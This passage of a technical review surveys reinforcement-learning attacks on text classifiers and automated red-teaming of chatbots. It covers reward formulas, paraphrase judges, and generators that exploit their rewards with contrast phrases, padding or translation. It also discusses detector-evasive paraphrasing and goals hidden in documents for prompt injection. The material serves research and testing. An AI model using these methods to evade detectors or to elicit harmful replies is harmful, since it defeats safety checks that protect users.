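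A filter is most informative if it uses a score that was not part of the reward. A generator trained to raise one encoder's similarity score is almost guaranteed to pass a filter that uses the same encoder. Human checking at the end avoids this problem and is practical when the aim is a list of a few hundred failures. It can't solve the problem during training, when every sample must be scored to compute the reward.

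### Language models as judges

Large language models can now judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and on some tasks they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators and a Gemini model judged whether 150 attack prompts meant the same as their originals. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each annotator, and 0.63 between the annotators. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) found a similar 0.61 among people judging whether rewritten claims were equivalent, though the same people agreed perfectly on whether the claims were coherent. Whether two texts mean the same thing is partly subjective, so no judge can agree with everyone.

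Judges can also be accurate in what they accept but reject many good edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two models to check 529 restaurant reviews that had been edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Human labels showed that 83% of the edits had worked. Among the edits that both models approved, the figure was 94%, but half of the good edits failed the check. Repeating the check on accepted edits in a different order reversed between 6% and 14% of the verdicts.

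The results were much worse on text from a reinforcement-learning attack. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, attacked models that mark the relevant part of a picture in answer to a question such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" Like Zang and colleagues, they train a new policy for each input. It samples vectors near the vector of the original question and turns them back into text. The reward is

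$$R = -\operatorname{IoU}(\hat{m}, m),$$

where IoU measures the overlap between the marked area $\hat{m}$ and the correct area $m$. A separate penalty keeps the centre of the sampling close to the original vector. Language models then judge which rewrites are valid paraphrases. To test these judges, Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs by hand, some from their own method and some from other attacks:

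| Judge | Accepted rewrites that were valid | Valid rewrites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, simple prompt | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt | 53.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt and filters | 67.1% | 84.7% |
| Llama-Nemotron, simple prompt and filters | 79.8% | 60.4% |

The filters reject rewrites that change the capitalisation or final punctuation, or that have an embedding similarity below 0.825. Zinkovich and colleagues chose the third set-up and describe it as strongly aligned with human judgement, but a third of the rewrites it accepts are invalid. For each question, their procedure then picks the accepted rewrite that most reduced the victim model's performance. This favours any invalid rewrites that the filters accepted, so the share of false alarms among the final successes could be even higher.

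The judges also wrongly accepted an attack that turned "the youngest person" into a riddle, asking for whoever would stand nearest the front "if all people in the image were lined up in order of birth". The person at the front of that line would be the oldest. A victim model that marked the oldest person would be answering the new question correctly, but the test would count this as a failure.

Similarity scores can also miss a reversal of meaning in a long text. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026), seven language models rated the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100, where the only difference was one altered sentence. A single sentence and its negation scored between 18 and 52 on average, depending on the model, so the scores do reflect a "not" that would barely change edit distance. But in texts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, GPT-5.6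 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A high score is defensible, since the two texts are nearly identical, but a filter that accepted any score of 90 or more would let a generator reverse the verdict of a long review with one word.

Scores also depend on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the description of each score band, one model's average for negated texts rose from 81 to 91. With a rubric that stressed equivalence rather than shared topics, the average fell to 64. A threshold that matches human judgement for one model and prompt may therefore not match it for a different model or prompt.

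A designer can avoid some of this by checking whether the label still applies instead of scoring similarity. *SANE* (2026), a method for testing automatic scorers, counts a generated test only if a panel of language models judges that the planned change suits what the scorer is meant to measure, that the text contains the change, and that the expected result still applies. A test can fail any of these conditions, so if each held 90% of the time, independently, only about 73% of tests would meet all three.

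The second and third conditions address common mistakes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied fixed rewriting rules to the inputs of language models and checked 967 apparent failures by hand. Of these, 62% were real, and faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

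It is less clear how well these judges would work as part of a reward. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a similar setup, in which a language model scores similarity from 1 to 10 and sends the result back to the model writing the attack. Raising the minimum score in that setup produces closer rewrites but fewer successful attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating judges and notes earlier findings that subtle changes to a text can alter their verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content became unreliable on the distorted text that attacks produce. A generator trained against a judge would have thousands of attempts to find changes that alter its verdicts. SPARTA's judges made mistakes even though its reward did not train the generator to satisfy them.

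## Fine-tuned paraphrasers and rewards that enforce constraints, 2022 to 2026

Wong's generator had to learn to write and to attack at the same time. From 2022, researchers instead started with a large pretrained model that already wrote good paraphrases, and used reinforcement learning only to steer it towards paraphrases that fool the victim model. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues introduced this approach in a short paper, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), and Roth and colleagues described the same design in full in 2024.

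Both papers train a T5 paraphraser with REINFORCE, a baseline and a KL penalty, and both give zero reward to any rewrite that fails a check. The 2024 paper mostly improves the evaluation. It adds a third task and uses a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. The 2022 paper used the test set for this, which tends to inflate the final result.

Starting from a paraphraser makes success common enough to learn from. One of the victim models classifies questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person or a place. Before any reinforcement learning, an average of 1.9 out of 48 paraphrases per question fooled this model and passed every check. That is 4% of samples, so a training batch of 64 would contain at least one success about 93% of the time.

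The KL penalty is meant to keep the generator fluent while it learns. Roth and colleagues average the log-ratio over the tokens, so that the penalty doesn't grow with length, and multiply it by 0.4. This constrains the generator only weakly. If training makes each token of a 20-token rewrite $e$ times as likely as it was under the original paraphraser, the whole rewrite becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely, but the penalty is only 0.4, compared with a maximum reward of 10.

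### A reward with five gates

A rewrite receives a reward only if it passes five tests. Most of the examples in the last column are rewrites that Roth and colleagues saw during training.

| What the test measures | Requirement | A rewrite it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rewrite contradicts the original, from an entailment model | Below 0.2 | The review with "fails to hit" changed to "hit" |
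| Cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors | At least 0.8 | A sentence about a different film |
| Probability that the rewrite is acceptable English | At least 0.5 | "safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye" |
| Difference in length | At most 30 characters | "safe conduct." |
| Contrast phrases added at the start or end | None | The review with "nonetheless" added at the end |

Let $\delta(x,x')$ be 1 if the rewrite passes all five tests and 0 otherwise. The reward is

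$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta(x,x')\,[P_l(x) - P_l(x')])\big),$$

where $P_l$ is the victim's probability for the correct label.

Suppose the victim gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the original review. Rewrite A lowers this to 0.75 and passes every test, with a similarity of 0.82, so its reward is $35 \times 0.20 = 7$. Rewrite B lowers it to 0.40, which fools the victim, but its reward is 0 because it fails one test, with a similarity of 0.79. With a similarity of 0.80, its reward would have been 19.25, capped at 10.

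Training then subtracts a baseline from each reward. At every validation phase, the generator produces 48 rewrites of each training text, and their average reward becomes that text's baseline. If the baseline for this review is 3, A has an advantage of +4 and B has an advantage of −3, ignoring the KL penalty. The update therefore makes B less likely, even though only B fools the victim.

The separate baselines help because some texts are much easier to attack than others. A reward of 2 is good for a text whose rewrites average 0.5 but poor for one whose rewrites average 8. With a single baseline of 4, the generator would learn to avoid its best rewrites of the harder text.

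The reward reaches its cap of 10 once the probability has fallen by 0.29, so a rewrite that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.66 gets the same reward as one that lowers it to 0.05, even though the victim still answers correctly in the first case. The cap stops a few very large drops from dominating the updates, and it may do little harm if few rewrites leave the probability at intermediate values.

### Exploits and the rules they led to

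Roth and colleagues kept changing the reward as the generator found ways to exploit it, and added the last two tests by trial and error. One blocks very short sentences such as "safe conduct.", which is 82 characters shorter than the original. The other blocks words such as "however" and "nonetheless", which the generator had been adding to the beginning or end of a review to soften it.

They left the first three tests to catch other exploits. The generator translated "ambitious" into French, inserted Unicode characters, and wrote that the film "fails to fail to hit" its target, which reverses the meaning. The length limit also doesn't stop the padding described earlier, because the six added "and"s take up 24 characters and the two added phone numbers 26, both within the 30-character allowance.

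The generator also seems to have learned to get around the rule on contrast phrases. One original review criticizes unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of "quirky hipness". All eight rewrites that the paper prints for the best decoding method end with "but there is something" or a truncated version of it. This ending softens the review much as "nonetheless" would, but it isn't on a list of linking phrases, and the full phrase adds only 23 characters.

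This reward limits perturbation size only through sentence length. Earlier rewards penalised each changed word or character, whereas this one lets the generator replace every word if the new sentence is about as long as the old one. That is sensible for a paraphraser, because penalising edits would discourage the restructuring that search programs can't do. However, it makes the reward more dependent on the similarity and contradiction models, which have to detect changes in meaning without relying on shared wording.

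### Forty-eight queries against a thousand

Roth and colleagues compared the generator with nine search attacks, all of which had to satisfy the same five tests. An attack on a text succeeds if at least one valid rewrite fools the victim. These are the results for film reviews and financial news, with four of the nine searches left out for a clearer view of the range:

| Attack | Reviews, success | Reviews, queries | News, success | News, queries |
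|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training, best decoding | 30.6% | 48 | 21.4% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE-R | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Medium-budget search with word vectors | 79.4% | 327 | 64.8% | 498 |
| Genetic algorithm (IGA) | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Strongest search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

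The strongest search succeeds somewhat more often than the trained paraphraser but needs 20 to 28 times as many queries. It also stops at one adversarial example, whereas the paraphraser's 48 rewrites include an average of 19.6 adversarial examples per review and 27.6 per news item.

Both results tables in Roth and colleagues' paper give success rates of 85.5% and 88.1% for the trained paraphraser, but the text gives the best rates as 61.9% and 82.0%. The tables are probably right about the best runs, because their rates match whole numbers of successes, 307 of 359 reviews and 140 of 159 news items. No whole number of successes gives either rate in the text. Roth and colleagues trained three times for each setting, so the rates in the text could be averages over those runs, but the paper doesn't explain them.

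If they are averages, a typical run on film reviews was much worse than the best one. Roth and colleagues also report large differences between random seeds, and for each setting they kept the run that did best on the validation set. Some runs failed to train properly. With one decoding method, the success rate on film reviews was 66.0% when they trained at a sampling temperature of 0.85 and 37.3% at 1.15, but with another method the higher temperature did better. These differences may be due more to chance than to temperature.

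The question-classification results are more reliable because they are averaged over three seeds. The trained paraphraser made two victim models misclassify 95.8% and 97.9% of questions, compared with 91.2% and 94.1% for the strongest search method, which used 130 to 150 queries. One rewrite changed "What do the Japanese call Japan?" to "How do the Japanese call Japan?", and the victim model classified the question as being about an abbreviation, which is an error even if the new wording is ungrammatical.

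These query counts exclude training. In each epoch, the generator writes one rewrite of each of the 2,972 training reviews, then 48 rewrites of each training and validation review to update the baselines and measure progress. Scoring them all takes about 163,000 queries, and training could last up to 100 epochs. Attacking all 359 test reviews with the strongest search takes about 350,000 queries, about as many as two epochs of training. A tester who needs to attack only a few hundred texts would use fewer queries with the search. Training the generator could take fewer queries if the five tests were run first and the victim were queried only on rewrites that pass.

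The comparison with the untrained paraphraser also helps show whether reinforcement learning does more than concentrate probability on rewrites that were already likely. Both models had 48 attempts at each text, so the success rates are equivalent to pass@48. With ordinary random sampling, training raised the rate from 30.6% to 46.8% on film reviews and from 20.8% to 83.6% on financial news. Training therefore did more than cut the number of attempts needed from 48 to one or two. The untrained paraphraser might still have caught up with a thousand attempts, which Roth and colleagues did not try.

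### What the success rate leaves out

Three people judged whether rewrites of 41 financial news items kept the original sentiment from an investor's point of view. All three were authors of the paper, but they did not know which method had produced each rewrite. The trained paraphraser kept the sentiment in 59% of cases, and the strongest search in 50%. The untrained paraphraser always kept it, but had fooled the victim model on only 18 of the 41 items. With so few items, chance could explain the gap between 59% and 50%.

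Multiplying 88.1% by 59% to get 52% doesn't reliably estimate how often the paraphraser really succeeds on news items. The 88.1% comes from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step, while the human check used a run with a more varied form of beam search. Roth and colleagues also chose the 41 items from those on which both trained attacks and searches succeeded, and balanced them across labels, so they aren't a random sample of the successes.

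The percentages also measure different things. The 88.1% is the share of original texts with at least one success, whereas the judges rated individual rewrites, usually 6 to 12 per text. If each rewrite independently had a 59% chance of keeping its label, at least one of six would keep it 99.5% of the time. If the rewrites of a text either all kept the label or all lost it, the chance would be only 59%.

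Rewrites of the same text often seem to share a fault. All eight printed beam-search rewrites of a news item about a company cutting up to ten jobs describe the cuts as a success, for example with "will also see success in reducing". An investor could reasonably read this as better news than the original, in which case the victim model's "positive" label would be correct. Roth and colleagues note that the generator learns phrases that shift sentiment and inserts them in many texts, which they consider less desirable than a paraphrase tailored to each text.

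### TPRL and mutual implication

A second fine-tuned paraphraser, Targeted Paraphrasing via RL (TPRL), returned to the weighted sum but used a stricter measure of meaning. Kassem and Saad describe it in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*. To get varied output, they removed pairs of paraphrases that shared more than half their words or kept the shared words in much the same order. They trained the language model FLAN-T5 on the remaining 76,857 pairs, then trained it further with a variant of PPO that samples only from the more probable tokens.

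The reward gives equal weight to fooling the victim and to mutual implication (MI), which uses an entailment model in both directions:

$$r(x,x') = 0.5\,\big(1 - P_l(x')\big) + 0.5\,\text{MI}(x,x'), \qquad \text{MI}(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(x \Rightarrow x') + E(x' \Rightarrow x)\big].$$

$E(x \Rightarrow x')$ is the model's score for how well the rewrite follows from the original. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 is subtracted from the total. Before computing the reward, the program generates ten candidates and keeps the one that a separate tool rates best for adequacy and fluency, so fluency affects training even though it isn't in the formula.

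Kassem and Saad chose MI because BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar. The sentences share most of their words, and the two products appear in similar contexts. But buying an iPad doesn't imply buying a laptop, or vice versa, so MI should be close to zero.

This makes the sum safer than Wong's. A copy of the original has an MI of about 1 and scores at least 0.5, even if the victim model gives the correct label a probability of 1. Unrelated text has an MI of about 0 and scores at most 0.5, so it can't score higher than a copy. Under Wong's reward, nonsense could, because cosine similarity still gave it part of the reward.

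Averaging the entailment scores from the two directions still leaves a smaller loophole. "Safe conduct is well-intentioned" follows from the original review, but the review doesn't follow from it, so its MI is about 0.5. If the victim gives it a 10% probability of being negative, its reward is $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$. A full paraphrase with an MI of 0.95 that lowers the probability to 70% gets only 0.625. The reward therefore favours leaving out the criticism, even though doing so changes the correct label. Using the lower of the two scores instead of their average would give the shortened sentence an MI near zero.

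Annotators judged only 36 of TPRL's rewrites of film reviews and found 72% valid, compared with 51.5% for SCPN, which paraphrases using grammatical templates, and 32.2% for StyleAdv, which changes the writing style. With so few examples, the true figure for TPRL could plausibly be between 56% and 84%. It is also unclear what the annotators judged. According to the main text, they decided whether the sentiment matched, but according to the instructions in the appendix, they decided whether two sentences had the same meaning, "fully or partially".

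### Training victims on the rewrites

Kassem and Saad wanted the rewrites mainly as extra training data. They discarded those with an MI below 0.5, added the rest to the original training set with their original labels, and retrained each classifier from scratch. They did this for five classifiers and five datasets covering film reviews, news topics, hate speech and offensive tweets.

Accuracy on the ordinary test sets rose in 19 of the 23 reported cases, by about half a percentage point on average. Much of this gain may come from having more paraphrases, whether or not they target the victim. In the 12 cases with a result for the untrained paraphraser, TPRL's examples did better in nine, by an average of 0.4 points. One case, DeBERTa on hate speech, accounted for more than half of that total gain.

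The five classifiers averaged 70% accuracy on the untrained paraphraser's output and 38% on TPRL's. After retraining, accuracy on TPRL's examples rose by about 8 points, so their predictions still differed from the assumed label more than half the time. Some of those predictions were presumably correct. If 28% of the labels no longer fit, as the human check suggests for film reviews, even a perfect classifier would score only about 72%.

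To test transfer, they retrained classifiers on examples that a generator had learned to write for a different classifier. On two-way film-review sentiment, the retrained classifier improved in 14 of 17 cases. Examples aimed at DeBERTa or RoBERTa-base raised BERT-large's accuracy from 91.43% to 93.24%, while examples aimed at BERT-large itself raised it to 92.58%. These results fit the paper's description of the attack policy as "universal", but they would also fit the simpler explanation that varied paraphrases help any classifier a little. The experiment did not measure how often the generator fools a classifier it wasn't trained on.

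Retraining a classifier on examples aimed at a different one sometimes lowered its accuracy. On offensive tweets, RoBERTa-large fell from 85.93% to 72.09% after retraining on examples aimed at BERT-base. Several classifiers retrained on the output of other attacks also scored exactly 72.09%, which suggests that these classifiers had started to give every tweet the same label.

The generator trained against BERT-base on hate speech received only low rewards and never learned to attack. Kassem and Saad call this "generator collapse" and left the run out of their results. They also list the single scalar reward as a limitation, because the problem has two goals, and suggest multi-objective reinforcement learning as an alternative.

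### Searching among sentence vectors

Both of these paraphrasers learn from many texts and apply what they learned to new ones. SPARTA, whose paraphrase judges accepted too much, attacks image-marking models and starts over for each question. Zinkovich and colleagues encode the question as a vector $z_0$ with SONAR, a pretrained autoencoder, and sample new vectors from a Gaussian. PPO adjusts the Gaussian's centre $\mu$, which starts at $z_0$, and a separate spread for each coordinate.

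The advantage is that every sample is a complete sentence from a decoder trained to write sentences, and the policy only has to learn a centre and a spread. The reward depends only on the overlap between the marked and correct areas, so only a penalty proportional to $\lVert \mu - z_0 \rVert^2$ discourages changes in meaning. This distance partly reflects properties other than meaning. Zinkovich and colleagues found one coordinate whose correlation with sentence length was −0.956, so the penalty also discourages paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the length.

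The experiments covered six versions of three victim models on two datasets. SPARTA succeeded on 23.1% to 44.5% of questions, meaning that it found a paraphrase that the automatic judges accepted and that reduced the overlap by at least 10%. PAIR, which has a language model revise its paraphrase after seeing the victim's score, succeeded on 14.0% to 31.8%. SPARTA did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

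However, SPARTA had a much larger budget than PAIR. Its listed settings call for 100 rounds of 32 samples, or 3,200 answers from the victim model per question, while PAIR made ten revisions. SPARTA could also submit many more candidates to the judges, which wrongly accepted some. Zinkovich and colleagues suggest that future work build validity into generation. A gate like Roth and colleagues' would be one way to do that, but it would require running the judges on every sample.

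### Gates, sums and adjustable weights

Suppose a generator produces three rewrites of the same text. A and B are the two from the earlier example, and C is a mostly unrelated sentence that lowers the victim's probability by 0.90. The table gives the reward for each under a gate, under an equal-weight sum of the drop and the similarity, and under a third method that adds $\lambda$ times the amount by which similarity exceeds 0.8, with $\lambda = 2$.

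| Rewrite | Drop | Similarity | Gate | Sum | Adjustable weight, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The sum gives C a higher reward than A, so the generator can increase its reward by abandoning the meaning. The gate prevents this, but it gives B and C the same reward, so a generator that fails the tests gets no signal about how to improve. The gate therefore works best when the starting model already passes most of the tests, as Roth and colleagues' paraphraser did. Wong's generator, whose changes soon ruined the message, would have received almost no reward from such a gate.

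The third method is a sum too, but training sets its weight automatically. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, used it to train a paraphraser against classifiers that detect machine-written text. After each update, the weight changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\bar{S} - \tau)\big),$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity in the latest batch, $\tau$ is the required level and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If rewrites like C become common, the average falls below $\tau$, so $\lambda$ rises until they no longer pay. When the average is comfortably above $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and the generator can concentrate on the victim. Unlike a gate, the method gives B more credit than C even though both miss the threshold.

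Wang and colleagues compared this with fixed weights. They measured meaning with BERTScore and required an average score of 0.85. Each fixed weight in the table is the share of the reward given to meaning.

| Reward | Average BERTScore | Texts that evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.854 | 3.0% |
| Evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 0.805 | 91.3% |
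| Fixed weight of 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7% |
| Meaning only | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| Adjustable weight | 0.857 | 72.5% |

Designers have to find a fixed weight by trial and error, and the results here do not change smoothly with the weight. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 halved the success rate and barely improved the similarity. A weight between 0.5 and 1 would probably have reached the required similarity of 0.85, but perhaps with little evasion left. The adjustable weight met the requirement in one run and kept most of the success.

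However, the requirement applies only to the average. If half the rewrites have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half have 0.76, the average of 0.855 satisfies the constraint, but a gate at 0.85 would reject half of them. Each bad rewrite gives a tester a false alarm, even when the average is acceptable. Similarity is also measured with BERTScore, which fails to distinguish iPads from laptops. Wang and colleagues did not test a gate, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a gate or an adjustable weight produces more valid examples. One could use both, with the adjustable weight during training and the gate on the finished rewrites.

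*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) still uses the fixed sum, adding the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors to a reward for evading two detectors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, StealthRL's rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.613, the lowest of any paraphraser in the table.

A method published in November 2026 drops the meaning term altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, returned to editing single tokens. They train a small part of a BERT model, about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, to propose replacements that fool a particular victim. Their reward is a weighted average,

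$$r(x,x') = \alpha\,\big[P_l(x) - P_l(x')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,S(x,x'),$$

with similarity $S$ from the Universal Sentence Encoder. In a separate set of experiments on chat models, they tried 99 combinations of $\alpha$, the number of edits and three versions of the first term, and none was consistently better. They settled on $\alpha = 1$, which leaves only the drop in probability, and a limit of three edits.

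The limit on edits may explain why the similarity term made so little difference. If a program can replace only three tokens, similarity can vary less, and the limit partly enforces what the reward would otherwise have to enforce alone. The paraphrasers had reduced the requirement of small perturbations to a limit on length, but this attack makes it a rule again.

On three sets of entailment problems, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.03%, 0.90% and 0.80%, using 13 to 16 queries per text. The same procedure with an untrained BERT reduced it to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10%, so most of the drop comes from the search around the model rather than from reinforcement learning. In one example, replacing the full stop after "people" with a "g" made the classifier change its answer, which is clearly an error. But changing one word can also change whether one sentence follows from another.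 With no check on the label and an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.73, the classifier may have answered correctly for the altered text in some of the other attacks counted as successes.

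## Red-team generators for language models and the loss of variety, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, researchers trained generators to write prompts that lead a chatbot to give harmful replies. This is a form of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Testers can check a classifier's label for a film review against the correct label, but a chatbot has no single correct reply.

Red-team generators usually have no original sentence to rewrite, so their reward omits semantic preservation and perturbation size. It keeps the other two of the four usual goals, making the victim fail and writing fluently. A classifier trained to recognise harmful text determines whether the victim has failed, while fluency depends mainly on the KL penalty. This set-up avoids false alarms from rewrites that change the label, but every result depends on the classifier.

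### Half a million questions for a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The generator was also Gopher, and it wrote questions to open a conversation. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability $r$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward for a question $x$ and a reply $y$ was

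$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log\big(1 - r(x,y)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a question mark} \\ -3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The formula in the paper has a stray $p$ after the logarithm.) The reward is 2.3 for a reply with $r = 0.9$ and 4.6 for one with $r = 0.99$, so raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9. The generator can therefore get much more reward by finding the questions that make the classifier most certain, even if it already has plenty that count as successes.

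Perez and colleagues reached this stage gradually, which eased the problem of sparse reward. Gopher first wrote 500,000 questions without any training, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier called offensive. They fine-tuned Gopher on those questions, then started reinforcement learning from the result, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}.$$

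They tried three values of $\alpha$. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question overlaps with the most similar one in a sample of 1,000 others. A higher score means less variety. They also calculated the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
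| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the generator did slightly better than the human testers at a similar level of variety. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.35 doubled the success rate but removed most of the variety. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the same unusual word, because the generator had converged on one hypothetical situation that often drew an offensive reply. This collapse was milder than the one in 2017, when the output stopped being language. The questions were still fluent and effective, but a developer would learn little more from reading a hundred of them than from reading ten.

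### Why one prompt wins

Suppose a generator can write only two prompts. Prompt A draws a harmful reply 60% of the time and prompt B 50% of the time. If the generator writes A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$J = 0.6\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.1\,p.$$

This rises until $p = 1$, so the best generator always writes A. A tester would want both prompts, since they may expose different faults, but the objective does not reward producing both. If both prompts succeeded equally often, $J$ would be the same for every $p$, so the reward would not correct a chance drift towards one of them.

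The KL penalty helps only up to a point. Add a harmless prompt C, which never succeeds, and let the pretrained model write C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 9% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |

A strong penalty keeps A and B fairly balanced, but the generator still writes mostly harmless prompts. A weak penalty removes the harmless prompts but also most of B. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the penalty in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). No setting they tried produced both high success and high variety.

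### Paying for prompts unlike earlier ones

Hong and colleagues changed the reward so that a prompt loses value when the generator repeats it. For an input $z$, a prompt $x$ and the victim's reply $y$, the generator maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x \mid z)}{\rho(x \mid z)} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{cos}}(x).$$

$R$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, and $\rho$ is the pretrained model. The third term is an entropy bonus, which pays for randomness. The last two are novelty rewards, which compare the prompt with all the prompts $H$ that the generator has written so far. One penalises shared word sequences and the other penalises similar sentence vectors $\phi$:

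$$B_{\text{cos}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x' \in H} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

The paper prints a sum over $H$, but Hong and colleagues' program presumably takes an average, because they describe the novelty rewards as bounded by 1 and a sum over tens of thousands of prompts would swamp the other terms. Both novelty rewards have a weight of 1, the entropy bonus 0.01 and the KL penalty 0.001. For instructions, they also subtract a separate classifier's probability that the prompt is gibberish.

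In the two-prompt example, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.2 and A makes up 90% of the history. The average similarity to the history is then 0.92 for A and 0.28 for B. If only the cosine term is added to the success rate, the reward is $0.60 - 0.92 = -0.32$ for A and $0.50 - 0.28 = 0.22$ for B, so training now favours B. The two rewards are equal when A makes up 56% of the history.

The entropy bonus alone would achieve much less. If A and B start equally likely, these weights for the bonus and the KL penalty give target odds of $e^{0.1/0.011}$, or about 9,000 to 1, in favour of A. Hong and colleagues found that the bonus increased variety only slightly. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped more, but far less than the novelty rewards did.

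Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters, as their generator and trained it three times in each setting. When the victim's task was to continue film reviews, novelty rewards made the prompts more varied without reducing the share of toxic replies. Against two victims that follow instructions, the rewards increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues attribute this to successful prompts being harder to find in the instruction-following task, so that more exploration helps. They also tested a reward for variety in the victim's *replies*, but the prompts remained repetitive because one prompt can draw many different replies.

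Hong and colleagues measured variety over every prompt that the generator wrote during training, between 40,000 and 100,000 per run. A generator could repeat one kind of prompt until it stopped being novel, then switch to another. The full set of prompts would be varied even though the generator produced little variety at any one time. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with the same kind of novelty reward and drew 1,024 prompts from it after training. The successful ones fell into only four groups of similar prompts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues used a different victim model and classifier, so this doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' result, but it suggests that testers should save the failures found during training instead of relying on the final generator.

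### Many goals and several attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, get much of the variety from a separate step. A language model first writes a long list of goals, such as having the victim urge daily exercise, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether the victim did it. The generator then receives one goal at a time. For harmful content, the reward for a successful attack is

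$$R(y) = 0.5\, P\big(\text{yes} \mid y,\, q_g\big) + 0.5\, M(y),$$

where $q_g$ is the question for goal $g$, a language model supplies the probability of "yes", and $M$ is the score from a general classifier of harmful content.

A generator can no longer get the full reward by repeating one prompt, because the question changes with the goal. But the reward is a weighted sum, so it can still favor prompts that ignore the goal. Such a prompt gets 0.5 if it always achieves $M = 1$, while a prompt that follows the goal and succeeds on both measures 40% of the time gets only 0.4. Multiplying the two scores would give the prompt that ignores the goal a reward of zero.

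Beutel and colleagues also applied the method to instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the victim model reads. In this setting, the reward uses only the question specific to each goal. A general classifier would not work because an attacker might want almost anything, including a reply in a different language.

When the generator was given varied goals, its prompts looked varied by the usual measures, but Beutel and colleagues noticed that it still relied on a few tactics. So they let it make several attempts at each goal, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded each new one for succeeding and for differing from them. Their measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, because two prompts about different topics can seem very different while using the same tactic. They report that the resulting attacks are highly effective and considerably more varied than those of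 earlier methods.

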